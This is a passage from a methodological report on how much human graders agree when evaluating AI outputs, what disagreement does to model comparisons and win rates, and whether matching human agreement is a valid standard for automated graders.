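The scientists agreed least about significance when agreement is measured by agreement rate or AC1, but most about it when measured by kappa. This is because nearly all the criticisms passed the tests for correctness and evidence, and kappa tends to be low when nearly all ratings are the same. Kim and colleagues therefore prefer AC1 and describe agreement on correctness and evidence as almost perfect.

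That description is too generous if the purpose is to find mistaken criticisms. The scientists agreed on whether 779 criticisms were correct. They both accepted 743 of these, the number that went on to the next question, so they both rejected only 36. They disagreed on the other 129. When one scientist called a criticism wrong, the other usually thought it was right. Agreement is high enough to estimate what share of a reviewer's criticisms are correct, as long as the scientists are about equally strict, but too low for an editor to use the verdicts to decide which criticisms to ignore.

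### Questions with a definite answer

Singh and colleagues say that near-unanimous verdicts are to be expected because their criteria specify computed values, tolerances, required fields and explicit formatting rules. Graders make yes-or-no checks, such as whether a command lists the right files or a spreadsheet contains the required total.

In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (Samway, Takagi and colleagues, 2026), graduate students agreed more often when labelling the position a text took than when giving their own opinions. The study examined how language models respond to scenarios in which a government restricts a right, for example by detaining suspects without charge. Two students read 100 of the models' responses and labelled the position each one took on a five-point scale from strong rejection to strong endorsement. They chose the same label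 56% of the time and were within one point of each other 95% of the time. Four students also used the scale to give their own views of 20 scenarios. Pairs of these students chose the same point 21% of the time, compared with the 19% expected by chance given how often each student used each point.

The exact difference between 56% and 21% means little, because the two exercises used different people and texts, and 20 scenarios is a small sample. But the students agreed fairly well on what a response said and hardly at all on whether a government was justified. One student strongly endorsed 40% of the restrictions, and another strongly endorsed none. Samway and colleagues think this probably reflects real ethical disagreement. If so, better instructions would not remove it.

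Graders can disagree even when a question has a definite answer, if that answer is hard to find. Whether a criticism of a paper is correct is mostly a factual matter, yet kappa for this question was only 0.28 in the study by Kim and colleagues. To answer it, a scientist may need to understand a specialised method, read the supplementary files and know what is normal practice in the field, whereas an instructor marking a one-line command has the correct solutions at hand.

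Graders who know the facts can also disagree about the threshold for a label. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), a non-expert and a professional annotation team labelled what became of research questions in astronomy. They chose the same label only 41 to 44% of the time, with a kappa of 0.17. The paper attributes this to labelling instructions that never settled how sceptical to be before calling a question "substantially resolved". One grader might accept a single convincing study, while another might wait until most astronomers agree.

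### Narrow criteria

In the exam and in MKA, the people who wrote the rubrics had made most of the difficult decisions before grading began. The exam's instructors had refined their rubric over several terms. It listed accepted solutions, common mistakes, and the points to deduct for each mistake. MKA averages 71 criteria per task, and its experts spent three to eight hours on each task, including solving it and writing the rubric. The graders then had to check whether the work met each criterion, without deciding how much each criterion mattered.

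Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, show how much graders can differ when they write their own rubrics. Three people with experience of grading business-school work each wrote rubrics for the same ten questions and used them to grade the same AI answers. All three could read the instructor's solution. The rubrics had about 11 criteria on average, and two people's rubrics for the same question differed by an average of 3.6 criteria. Only 46.7% of the pairs of scores were within ten percentage points of each other, and one answer's scores ranged from 0% to 100%.

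Ten answers give only 30 pairs of scores, so the 46.7% is a rough estimate. The graders later compared their rubrics with ones an AI model generated, and in 96% of cases they judged the two closely aligned, or different but still valid. So more than one rubric can be reasonable for the same question, and each can produce a different score. The 99.8% agreement in MKA is among experts who all use the same rubric, so it doesn't show that another expert would have written similar criteria or given them the same weights.

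Sharing a rubric doesn't guarantee agreement either. The experts in the medical study used the same rubric dimensions but had no practice session to compare scores. Hou and colleagues suggest adding examples of each level. The experts also ran the skills themselves on representative tasks. If a skill gave one expert a good result and the other a poor one, their scores would differ even if they had the same standards.

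Giving graders fewer options does not necessarily help either. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) studied ratings of the reasons that people in forecasting tournaments gave for their predictions. Among 850 pairs of raters who had rated at least 100 of the same explanations, the average correlation was 0.33 on a five-point scale. It fell to 0.26 when the researchers merged the ratings into three levels, and to 0.15 with two. Merging discards information about how strongly a rater liked an explanation but leaves the question just as vague. With two levels, raters agreed 68.6% of the time, nearly the same rate as the experts in GDPval, but kappa was only 0.12.

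### Expertise

Experts took part in both the most and the least consistent of these studies, so expertise alone explains little of the variation in agreement. Kim and colleagues matched scientists to papers in their own subfields and still found low kappas. In Norwegian grant review, outside specialists agreed less than general panel members did.

A direct test of whether experts agree more than laypeople would have both groups grade the same items under the same instructions. *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026) comes close, with two experts and a group of non-experts rating AI-generated analyses of lung-cancer data. For overall quality, the ICC was −0.15 among the experts and 0.11 among the non-experts. But the sample was small, the two ICCs are of different forms, and not every non-expert rated every analysis. Because of these limits, the study doesn't show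 that non-experts agree more, but it gives no support to the idea that experts do.

Expertise can still make verdicts more accurate, since a layperson cannot tell whether a valuation uses the wrong discount rate.

### Closeness in quality

A negative ICC, such as the experts' −0.15, usually means that the items differed so little that the graders' disagreements obscured any real differences. The two experts' scores for the same analysis differed by 0.67 points on average, which is more than the effect the study was looking for, a 0.39-point benefit from giving the AI agents extra skills.

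*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) shows range restriction especially clearly. Four raters judged how far language models recognised a user's growing delusions, with each model's conversation on each day as one item. The ICC for one rater was 0.82 over all 449 items. Krippendorff's alpha, calculated separately for each model, was 0.84 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 but slightly negative for four models that stayed at the lowest stage of recognition throughout, even though the raters agreed most on those four.

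The exam answers, by contrast, varied widely in quality, which raised the ICC. About three quarters of them earned either full marks or nothing, which is close to the widest spread possible. If quality had varied half as much (measured by standard deviation) and the instructors' errors had stayed the same size, the ICC would have been 0.82 instead of 0.949. If it had varied a quarter as much, the ICC would have been 0.54. But the instructors' errors were also very small, with a variance only about 5% of the variance between answers.

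Closeness in quality does not explain the experts' low agreement on the medical skills. The average of the two experts' scores had a standard deviation of 13.0 points. With an ICC of 0.30, this implies a standard deviation of about 9 points for the skills' quality and about 13.5 for each expert's error. To reach an ICC of 0.75 with the same error, the skills' quality would have needed a standard deviation of about 23 points. The experts agreed on the verdict for 14 of the 15 skills for designing studies, even though these were the closest in quality, and for none of the 15 skills for academic writing.

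No study varied one of these factors while holding the rest constant. The exam and MKA both combine definite answers with detailed criteria, so we can't tell from their results how much each contributed to agreement. But agreement was low in the medical and business studies even though the graders were qualified and the work varied in quality, which suggests that agreement depends more on how the grading question is set than on who the graders are.

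### Beside peer review

The table compares these results with those for peer review. The reliability column gives the ICC or correlation for a single grader. Percentages marked "observed" come from actual comparisons, and the others are calculated from the reliability using the formula for agreement on pairs. The exam and the delusion study have no percentage because their scores were too bunched for the formula.

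| What people judged | Source | Kappa | Reliability | Pairs ordered alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journal manuscripts | Bornmann and colleagues | 0.17 | 0.34 | 61% |
| Austrian grant applications | Austrian Science Fund | | 0.26 | 58% |
| Telescope proposals | Carpenter and Corvillón | | about 0.2 | 56–57% (observed) |
| Forecasters' explanations | *Measuring Judgment Quality* | 0.24 | 0.33 | 61% |
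| Students' exam answers | Alonso-Carracedo and colleagues | 0.95 (weighted) | 0.95 | |
| AI and human professional work | Patwardhan and colleagues | | | 71% (observed, ties count half) |
| Skills for medical AI agents | Hou and colleagues | 0.27 (weighted) | 0.30 | 60% |
| AI analyses of cancer data | *Skill-Augmented AI Agents* | | −0.15 | about 50% |
| Models' recognition of delusions | *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* | | 0.82 | |
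| Correctness of criticisms | Kim and colleagues | 0.28 | | |
| Position taken by AI responses | Samway and colleagues | 0.43 | | |
| Criteria for professional tasks | Singh and colleagues | 0.996 | | |

When people judge the overall quality of complex work, they agree about as much on AI tools as reviewers do on manuscripts and grant applications. Journal reviewers and raters of forecasters' explanations both reach 61% agreement, and the experts on medical skills reach 60%. The much higher figures all come from narrower questions. There is no reason to expect a panel that scores AI research reports out of ten to be more reliable than peer review.

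GDPval's 71% agreement looks like an exception, though chance probably accounts for more of it than usual. One side of each pair was a professional's work, and for the weaker models nearly all the verdicts probably went the same way, which raises agreement by chance. If the pairs were a random sample with chance agreement of 50%, 71% would correspond to a reliability of about 0.61, nearly twice the figure for journals. It is still plausible that GDPval's experts were somewhat more reliable than peer reviewers, because they compared two responses to the same request, whereas a grant reviewer must weigh a study of malaria against one of hearing loss.

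### Whether agreement falls as models improve

Early language models made mistakes that anyone could see. If newer models mostly produce competent work with subtle flaws, people might agree less when they grade it. Samway and colleagues' results seem to fit this pattern. Their two students agreed on 56% of responses overall but only 18% of those from GPT-4o.

GPT-4o's 18% agreement is two matching labels out of 11 responses, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 48%. If the true rate were 56%, two or fewer matches out of 11 would occur about 1% of the time. But GPT-4o stands out because it had the lowest agreement of six models, and the chance that at least one of six would have agreement this low is roughly 7%. The students were also labelling positions, not quality, so a cautious or balanced response could be hard to classify whether or not it was good.

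GDPval is stronger evidence because it covered 220 tasks and three experts graded each piece of work. Patwardhan and colleagues found that agreement was highest for the less capable models. They explain that these models' work is easier to distinguish from a professional's and less likely to win. A wide gap in quality raises agreement by making the better piece of work easier to identify. If a model nearly always loses, agreement by chance also rises, from 52% to 78% in the earlier example. Readers would need each model's share of wins, ties and losses alongside its agreement rate to tell whether the experts found the better models harder to judge or their verdicts were just more evenly divided.

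The study of Persian idioms reports kappa for each model, and the results don't support the view of Hosseini and colleagues that agreement is lower on stronger models. When the models had to find an idiom for a given meaning, kappa was 0.82 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about the same for GPT-4.1, compared with 0.72 for DeepSeek-V3 and 0.66 for Gemma 3 27B. When they had to translate English idioms, kappa was 0.77 and 0.87 for the two DeepSeek models, and GPT-4.1 and Claude were both within that range.

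MKA's results also count against a general decline in agreement. Its experts agreed almost perfectly when they graded work by frontier models in late 2026. Those models were far more capable than the ones in GDPval. A better model meets more criteria, but that doesn't make it harder to tell whether it has met a particular one.

When graders make an overall comparison of two pieces of work, their agreement should depend more on the gap in quality than on how good either piece is. Suppose each grader sees the true difference in quality plus an independent error with a standard deviation of one unit. The graders would then agree 50% of the time if the two pieces were equally good, 73% if the gap were one unit, and 96% if it were two. Under these assumptions, agreement in a test like GDPval would fall as AI work approached the professionals' standard and rise again once it was clearly better.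 When graders compared two AI models' answers, agreement would stay low for as long as the models were closely matched, however good both became.

To test this, researchers could have the same graders judge work from several generations of models, using the same tasks and instructions, with at least two graders for every piece. They would need to report kappa and the distribution of verdicts for each generation. They would also need to mix the generations and hide from graders which one produced each piece, since graders who know the work comes from a newer model may search harder for flaws.

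## What disagreement does to a comparison between models

Developers usually run a human evaluation to find out which of two models is better, so they may not care whether any particular verdict is right. Hundreds of unreliable verdicts can add up to a reliable comparison, depending on the kind of errors graders make. Random mistakes pull the result towards a tie, but their effect becomes predictable as the number of items grows. Lasting differences between graders add uncertainty that grading more items doesn't remove.

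### How random errors shrink a win rate

A model's *win rate* is the share of comparisons that it wins. Suppose model A gives a better answer than model B to 70% of requests, and each grader recognises the better answer with probability 0.82, which corresponds to two graders agreeing on about 70% of items. A gets a win when its answer is better and the grader is right, or when its answer is worse and the grader is wrong:

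0.70 × 0.82 + 0.30 × 0.18 = 0.628

The evaluation will therefore show a win rate of about 63%. For a true win rate *w* and grader accuracy *q*, the general formula is

*measured win rate = 1/2 + (2q − 1)(w − 1/2)*

If graders have an accuracy of 0.82, the measured lead between two models is 64% of the true lead. Weak models therefore look better than they are. For example, a model that should win 10% of its comparisons will appear to win 24%.

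If graders are equally accurate for every pair of models, the shrinkage of win rates toward 50% doesn't change the order of the models. But it can mislead people who compare win rates from different evaluations. A model that truly beats a rival 65% of the time will score 62% with graders who are right 90% of the time. A better model that beats the same rival 70% of the time will score only 58% if its graders are right 70% of the time.

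An evaluator who knows *q* can undo the shrinkage by dividing the measured lead by 2*q* − 1. This turns 63% back into 70%, but it widens the margin of error by the same factor, so the evidence that A is better is no stronger. The evaluator also needs a way to estimate *q*, such as having two people grade some of the same items.

### More items or more grades per item

Suppose the evaluator can pay for 660 grades. They could have one person grade each of 660 items, or have three people grade each of 220 items and take the majority verdict, which is right with probability 0.82³ + 3 × 0.82² × 0.18 = 0.91.

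| | 660 items, one grade each | 220 items, majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each verdict | 82% | 91% |
| Measured win rate, if the true rate is 70% | 63% | 67% |
| Standard error | 1.9 points | 3.2 points |
| Lead over 50%, in standard errors | 6.8 | 5.2 |
| Chance of a significant result, if the true rate is 55% | 38% | 23% |

The majority vote gives an estimate closer to the truth, but the larger set of items gives stronger evidence that A is better. If the true win rate is 70%, either design will almost certainly detect the difference. If it is 55%, both will probably miss it, though the larger set has a much better chance of detecting it.

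In *Don't Label Twice*, Dorner and Hardt (2024) proved that when labels are sometimes wrong, the best way to find the better of two classifiers (programs that sort items into two classes) is to spend the budget on one label for each of many items, not on majority votes for fewer. The problem is much like a preference judgement, because whenever the two classifiers disagree about an item, one of them must be right and the label counts in favour of one of them.

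The calculation for 660 grades assumes that all graders are equally accurate on every item, that their errors are independent and favour neither model, and that there are no ties. It also assumes that extra items are free, which is often false. In GDPval, for example, each task came with a professional's own work to compare with the models' outputs. If an item costs *c* times as much as a grade, *N* items with *K* grades each cost as much as *N*(*c* + *K*) grades. With an accuracy of 0.82 and closely matched models, three grades per item are better value than one when an item costs more than about twice as much as a grade. If no more items are available, the evaluator can only buy more grades for the existing ones.

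### The choice of graders

So far each mistake has been an independent accident. But a grader who likes A's style may favour A on every item, and an evaluation that relies on that grader will favour A however many items it includes. The variance of a model's mean score has three parts:

*variance = item variance / N + grader variance / R + residual variance / (NK)*

*N* is the number of items, *K* the number of grades per item, and *R* the number of distinct graders, who share the work equally. Item variance reflects which requests happened to be in the test, and grader variance reflects differences in how severely graders score. The residual includes each grader's reactions to particular answers.

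Grading 660 items once is better than grading 220 items three times because the formula divides item variance by 660 instead of 220. The residual term is the same in both designs if the evaluator averages the grades, since *NK* is 660 in each. The grader term is also the same if the same people do the work.

To compare two models, researchers apply the formula to the difference between their scores. If every grader scores both models, each grader's severity cancels out, and the only grader variance left is in how much graders tend to favour one model over the other.

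In this invented example, each answer gets five grades on a scale from 1 to 5. Graders differ in severity with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and in their average preference for one model over the other with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. The quality gap between the models varies across requests with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the residual in each score also has a standard deviation of 1 point. The table gives the standard error of the measured gap.

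| Who grades | 200 items | 2,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| The same five people grade everything | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Five people grade model A and another five grade model B | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Fifty people each grade both models on a tenth of the items | 0.09 | 0.04 |

When the same five people grade every item, using ten times as many items reduces the standard error by only a quarter, because the error from differences between graders does not change. Spreading the same number of grades on the larger test across fifty graders reduces the standard error much more. When each model has its own graders, differences in how severely they grade no longer cancel out, and two identical models could easily score 0.3 points apart.

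Sadab and Sakhawat (2026), in *Two Emojis of Difference*, found this problem in their own benchmark, in which eight language models expressed the emotion of sentences in one to five emojis. Three fluent Bangla speakers each rated every model's emojis for the same 290 Bangla sentences on a five-point scale. When the researchers treated only the sentences as a random sample, 19 of the 28 pairs of models differed significantly. When they treated the graders as a sample too, none did. All three graders agreed on which model was better for only five of the pairs, and Claude 3 Haiku's rank ranged from first to last depending on which grader was left out.

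This doesn't prove that the models were equally good, because with three graders, only a large and very consistent difference would be significant. Sadab and Sakhawat put the reliability of the models' average scores at 0.34. Based on their figures, grading more sentences could raise it to only about 0.35, however many were added. They calculate that reaching 0.8 would take 27 graders.

Even 27 is probably too low, because the calculation treats all the variation in the models' average scores as real. The variance of those averages was 0.014. The three graders' disagreement about the models would produce, on average, a variance of about 0.023 even if the models were equally good. The data therefore show no sign of a real difference that extra graders could detect.

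### Tests of the trade-off

*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) compared evaluation designs using nearly 140,000 grades from professional translators. The translators marked errors in translations from English into German by 15 systems and into Chinese by 13, counting one human reference as a system in each language. Three translators graded every translation of each document, so the researchers could simulate smaller evaluations by drawing some of the grades at random. The researchers measured how often a repeat evaluation would preserve the order of every pair of systems that had differed significantly in the first.

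For a fixed number of grades, rankings were more stable with one grade per document than with two grades on half as many documents. This fits the variance formula, since both designs drew on the same small pool of translators and differed mainly in the number of items. Rankings were also more stable when the same translator graded every system's version of a document. For German, this roughly doubled the chance of a stable ranking compared with assigning translations without regard to who graded the others.

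Sharing the grading equally among translators made the German rankings more stable, but the Chinese rankings were more stable when a few translators did most of it. Riley and colleagues attribute this difference to the Chinese graders, who disagreed more about single documents but agreed more about which systems were best overall. If graders favour the same systems in the long run, it matters little who does most of the grading. The researchers also warn that a stable ranking can still be wrong.

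*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) recommends many more ratings per item. The study simulated people and models rating items, using distributions fitted to real data such as ratings of how toxic online comments are. One simulated model reproduced the human ratings, and the other deviated from them by a set amount. When the test measured how far each model's average rating was from the human average, adding ratings per item helped more than adding items, in some cases up to 100 ratings per item. With 1,000 items, detecting the difference between the models required at least 25 ratings per item. When the test only counted which model came closer on each item, adding items helped more.

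The disagreement over how many grades to collect is therefore partly about what the evaluation is for. One grade per item can show which model people prefer overall, but an evaluator who wants to know whether a model reproduces the distribution of people's opinions on each comment needs several grades per comment.

*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern for ratings in categories, such as toxic or not toxic. The study used simulations based on five datasets to find the fewest total ratings that would reveal the worse of two models. For accuracy against the most common human answer, one or two ratings per item were best for four of the datasets. For comparisons of the whole distribution of answers, 250 to 1,000 total ratings were enough, with 40 to 240 per item.

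Those budgets cover only one to eight items, which is enough in the simulation because the worse model has the same level of random error on every item. Real models may fail only on certain kinds of request, and a test of eight items would probably miss those failures. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) presents the method as a roadmap for benchmark designers, but a designer would first need to decide how many items it takes to cover the model's intended uses.

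Both sets of simulations treat every rating as if it came from a new person. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption by using datasets that record who gave each rating. In one, 123 people each rated the same 350 chatbot conversations for safety. The researchers simulated tests with 5,000 ratings and a difference in accuracy between the models. The p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if the models were equally good) was 0.019 when they drew a separate group of raters for each conversation, and 0.045 when the same group rated every conversation. An analysis that ignores who gave the ratings can therefore make the evidence look stronger than it is.

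For a dataset of online comments, where each batch of 20 had its own raters, taking the batches into account raised the necessary budget from 500 ratings to 2,500 when the test measured accuracy. It rose from 500 to 1,000 when the test measured distance from the distribution of human answers, and the best number of ratings per comment rose from 9 to 20. (These multiples are rough because the researchers tried only nine budgets.)

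Pandita and colleagues conclude that dataset creators should consider having more people rate each item, but their results don't show that this is the cheapest remedy. When the same people rate everything, *K* and *R* are the same number, so adding a person means adding a rating to every item. An evaluator who divides the items among many graders can increase *R* while still collecting one grade per item.

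### Reliable rankings from unreliable labels

*Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent, 2026) shows how much agreement can depend on the level of measurement. Four systems wrote short texts from data such as weather records and phone specifications, and three of the project's researchers marked the errors in 240 of these texts. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for the exact words they marked, the number of errors in each text, and each system's average number of errors.

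| Type of error | Single words | Texts | Systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect fact | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.81 |
| Claim that the data can't confirm | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Misleading | 0.02 | 0.03 | −0.07 |
| Other, such as bad grammar | 0.34 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| All errors | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.90 |

Graders who disagree about which words are wrong sometimes still agree on the number of errors. If one grader marks "5000 mAh" and another marks "Li-Ion 5000 mAh", they disagree about a word but have both found one error. Averaging over texts then removes much of the remaining noise. The Spearman-Brown formula applies to texts as well as to graders. If differences between systems account for only 5% of the variance in a grader's scores, the formula gives a reliability of 0.76 for the grader's averages over 60 texts. This assumes that the grader has no lasting preference for one of the systems.

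Agreement on systems was also high because the systems differed so much. Across the five kinds of data, two systems made 0.77 and 0.79 errors per text, and the other two made 2.0 and 2.6. An alpha of 0.90 shows that the graders could separate the good systems from the bad ones, but not that they would agree on which of the two nearly tied systems was better.

For misleading statements, the system averages are no more trustworthy than the individual labels. Each grader may have consistently applied a different idea of what counts as misleading, or such errors may have been too rare to compare.

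The translation grades show the same rise in agreement. Ignoring ties, two German graders put a pair of systems in the same order about 70% of the time on a single document and 85% of the time over all the documents they shared. For the Chinese graders, the figures were 65% and 93%. They agreed less than the German graders on single documents but more on the overall ranking, so agreement on labels doesn't reliably predict agreement on rankings.

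In the emoji study, each grader rated 290 sentences for every model, but averaging over that many sentences did not make the graders agree on how the models ranked. The correlations between their rankings were −0.36, 0.00 and 0.07. An evaluator can check for such disagreement by ranking the models separately from each grader's scores and comparing the rankings.

### Biases that graders share

Averaging reduces only those errors that differ between graders. Suppose two models give equally good answers, but A's are longer, and every grader picks the longer answer 60% of the time. A's win rate will be about 60% with one grader or a thousand. Majority voting makes the bias worse, with A winning about 65% of the items when three graders vote on each and 68% when five do. Adding items only makes the evaluator more confident in the false conclusion that A is better. With 660 items, a 60% win rate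 is about five standard errors from a tie. A confident tone would have the same effect as length if graders mistook it for accuracy. High agreement would not rule out a shared bias, because graders who share a bias also agree with one another.

In the emoji study, models that used more emojis got higher ratings, and average emoji use explained 78.7% of the variance between the models' scores. One grader's ratings rose by 0.33 points for each extra emoji and another's by 0.09, while the third's showed no clear effect. The average across the three was 0.13 points per emoji. The top model, Gemma 3 27B, used 2.4 more emojis per sentence than the bottom one, Grok 4 Fast, so this average effect alone would put Gemma 0.31 points ahead, close to the actual gap of 0.34. If these graders are typical, a larger panel would still favour Gemma by about the same amount.

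Sadab and Sakhawat also ran a comparison limited to cases where both models had used the same number of emojis for the same sentence, which left 2,599 pairs. Gemini 2.0 Flash rose from sixth place to first. The researchers call this a reversal of the leaderboard, which is too strong, since Gemma fell only from first to second. But the old and new rankings were weakly correlated (0.12).

The graders may still have been right to prefer more emojis, because several can express a mixed emotion better than one. Long answers raise the same difficulty, since they may contain more useful information. Comparing answers of equal length shows how much of a model's lead depends on length, but the evaluator still has to decide whether the extra length was useful.

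### What to report

Readers need to know how many people graded the answers and whether those people agreed about the models. This invented summary gives the main facts about a comparison:

> Twenty graders compared answers from models A and B to 400 requests, without knowing which model wrote which answer. Each gave the main verdict on 20 requests and a second verdict on five others. In the main verdicts, A won 58%, lost 34% and tied 8%, for a win rate of 62% when a tie counts as half a win. The 95% confidence interval is 57–67% if only the requests are treated as a random sample, and 54–70% if the graders are too. Fifteen of the 20 graders preferred A overall. On the 100 requests with two verdicts, graders agreed 66% of the time, compared with 46% expected by chance. A's answers were 30% longer on average. Where the two answers were of similar length, A's win rate was 55%.

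The second confidence interval is the one to use for predicting what other graders would say. A simple way to calculate it is to find each grader's win rate for A and treat those 20 numbers as the data. The interval becomes very wide with few graders, extending 4.3 standard errors either side of the mean with three graders, compared with 2.1 with 20.

The length comparison suggests that much of A's lead may depend on its longer answers. Evaluators should also check any other feature that graders might reward for its own sake, such as formatting. They should say how they chose the requests, because a confidence interval doesn't account for an unrepresentative set of requests.

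It also helps to publish each verdict with an anonymous code for its grader. Pandita and colleagues (2026) point out that public benchmarks often omit these codes. Without the codes, other researchers can't tell whether 1,000 verdicts came from five people or five hundred.

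## Human agreement as the standard for automated graders

Developers often accept an automated grader if it agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other. This *human-parity test* seems fair because no grader can agree with both of two experts who contradict each other. Patwardhan and colleagues found that on GDPval, two experts agreed 71% of the time, and an automated grader based on GPT-5 agreed with experts 66% of the time. The researchers still recommend expert grading. The 66% figure excludes 12 of the 220 tasks, including those the grader couldn't check because it had no internet access.

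### Why human agreement is not a ceiling

A grader could agree with an expert more often than the 71% of the time that the experts agree with each other. If the experts' errors are independent, 71% agreement means that each expert is right about 82% of the time. A perfect grader agrees with an expert whenever the expert is right, so it would agree about 82% of the time.

An imperfect grader with accuracy *a* agrees with an expert of accuracy *q* when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate *h* is

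*h = aq + (1 − a)(1 − q)*, and therefore *a = (h + q − 1) / (2q − 1)*

For GDPval, *h* is 0.66, which gives (0.66 + 0.82 − 1) / 0.64 = 0.75. The grader would be wrong about 25% of the time and an expert about 18%, a gap of about seven points, compared with five points in agreement. A grader with 71% agreement would be as accurate as one expert, and one with 75% agreement would be right about 89% of the time.

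These figures are approximate because GDPval gives half credit for ties. This is equivalent to settling each tie with a coin toss, except when both graders call a tie, which gets full credit.

The calculation also assumes that every task is equally hard. Suppose the better work is obvious to every expert on 42% of the tasks, and the experts choose at random on the other 58%. They would still agree 42% + 29% = 71% of the time. But a perfect grader would now agree with an expert only 71% of the time, because it couldn't predict the random choices. GDPval's 66% would mean that its grader got 88% of the obvious tasks right, while the experts got all of them right. As long as experts are right at least half the time on every task, a perfect grader would agree with an expert between 71% and 82% of the time. This figure is lower when the experts' disagreement is more concentrated on particular tasks.

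Correlations have a similar limit. A grader that reported the items' quality exactly would correlate with one person's scores at √*r*, while a second person would correlate with them at only *r*. For journal reviewers, these values are 0.58 and 0.34. If the standard is the average of several people's scores, *r* is the reliability of that average. The average of three NIH reviewers has a reliability of 0.61, which would allow a correlation of at most 0.78.

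Sandström and Thelwall (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, write that low reliability among reviewers sets an upper bound on how well any other system can agree with them. This is true, but the bound is higher than the reviewers' agreement with each other. They had six medium-sized language models score 142 Swedish medical fellowship applications from 1994. The models' scores had an average correlation of 0.22 with the experts' scores, and the best model reached 0.33. For the 26 applications that went to two panels, the panels' scores had a correlation of 0.62. By the square-root rule, a perfect grader could have reached about 0.79 against one panel, so the experts' disagreement does little to excuse the models. (With only 26 applications, the panels' true correlation could be anywhere from 0.32 to 0.81.)

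### Shared errors

All these inferences fail if people make the same mistakes. In the earlier case, two people agree on 71% of the AI answers. Both accept the 20% that are confidently written but false, and each is right about 76% of the time on the rest. A perfect grader would reject that 20%, so it would agree with a given person only 0.8 × 0.76 = 61% of the time and fail the human-parity test. A grader that accepted the same false answers and was as accurate as a person on the rest would pass.

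Models can also share errors that people don't make. In the Swedish study, the models' scores had an average correlation of 0.34 with each other but only 0.22 with the experts' scores. If the models had agreed only because they all detected the quality that the panels were looking for, each would have had a correlation of about 0.58 with that quality and about 0.46 with a panel's scores. Much of their agreement therefore came from something other than that quality. The models did about as well with only a title and summary as with the full proposal, which Sandström and Thelwall take as a sign that they were guessing from patterns in the text. The experts could also consider the applicant's reputation and host laboratory, which the models could not see.

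Grading errors that depend on who produced the work are especially harmful in a test that compares models. GDPval's automated grader agreed less with the experts on work by OpenAI's more capable models, and Patwardhan and colleagues link this to evidence that models favour their own answers. A grader could match human agreement on average and still give one developer's models an undeserved lead.

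### Low agreement and lopsided verdicts

When there is no right answer, matching human agreement is not evidence of accuracy. If readers have different tastes in poetry, a grader that always chose the more popular poem would agree with a random reader more often than another reader would. It would predict the majority's taste well, but it would be no more correct than a reader who preferred the other poem.

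The test is easy to pass when people give most answers the same verdict. In the earlier example of an improved model, two people each accepted 93 of 100 answers and agreed on 90. An automated grader that accepted every answer without reading it would agree with each person on 93, more than the two people agreed with each other, but its kappa with each would be zero.

The test is also weak when human graders barely agree. The table assumes that both verdicts are equally common and that errors are independent. The last column gives the number of items needed for an 80% chance of showing that a grader at human parity is better than a coin toss.

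| Two people agree | A perfect grader agrees with one person | Items needed |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 66% | 780 |
| 61% | 73% | 160 |
| 71% | 82% | 42 |
| 85% | 92% | 13 |

When human graders agree with each other 55% of the time, an automated grader can match them by doing slightly better than guessing, and a test with 100 items could easily fail to distinguish it from guessing. Even with thousands of items, the result would show only that the grader is about as accurate as one unreliable person.

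### Texts that divide people and models

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, tested how closely models' agreement with people follows people's agreement with each other. They drew 100 texts from each of 14 published political science studies that had sorted texts into categories. Thirteen language models and the three researchers themselves, all doctoral students, then labelled every text using the same written instructions. The researchers did no practice round and did not discuss difficult cases.

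People agreed much more on some questions than on others. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.87 on whether a text was negative campaigning and −0.02 on whether a speech was emotive. In the seven studies where people agreed most, their average alpha was 0.61, and every model except the oldest had an alpha of 0.47 to 0.64 with them. In the other seven studies, the people's average alpha was 0.28, and the same models had alphas of 0.29 to 0.44 with them.

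In the second group, the models agreed with people more than people agreed with each other. This would be possible if the models were closer to the common reading of a text than any one person was, since the square-root limit for an alpha of 0.28 is about 0.53. But the way the studies were grouped probably explains part of it. Each alpha is imprecise because each study had only 100 texts, and some had very few positive labels. Sorting the studies by the people's alpha puts values that are low by chance in the second group and values that are high by chance in the first, so human agreement looks too low in the second group and too high in the first. Over all 14 studies, the people's alpha averaged about 0.45, which is within the models' range.

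The models also had trouble with the same texts as the people. In the more reliable studies, the models matched the third person's label 89% of the time when the other two people agreed about a text, and 66% of the time when they disagreed. Two models picked at random disagreed on about 8% of the texts that all three people labeled the same way, and on about a quarter of the rest.

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that much of the disagreement comes from ambiguous texts and instructions, so a model that disagrees with a human label is not necessarily wrong. To test this, they rewrote the instructions for one study, adding clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. Alpha among the human labelers rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and alpha between the humans and several of the newer models reached 0.54 to 0.64. Two of the smaller models got worse, perhaps because the new instructions were more complicated.

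The rewritten instructions are good evidence of ambiguity in that study. The overlap in difficult texts is less conclusive, because a text with a definite but obscure meaning would also divide both groups. The experiment also cannot detect a mistake that every person and every model made. It matters for the human-parity test mainly because it shows that errors are not spread evenly, so a perfect grader's agreement with one person would be lower than the simple formula predicts.

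The study also recruited 165 online workers, who consistently agreed with the three researchers less than the models did. A developer who used such workers as the standard could make a grader pass more easily without improving it.

### When five people agree

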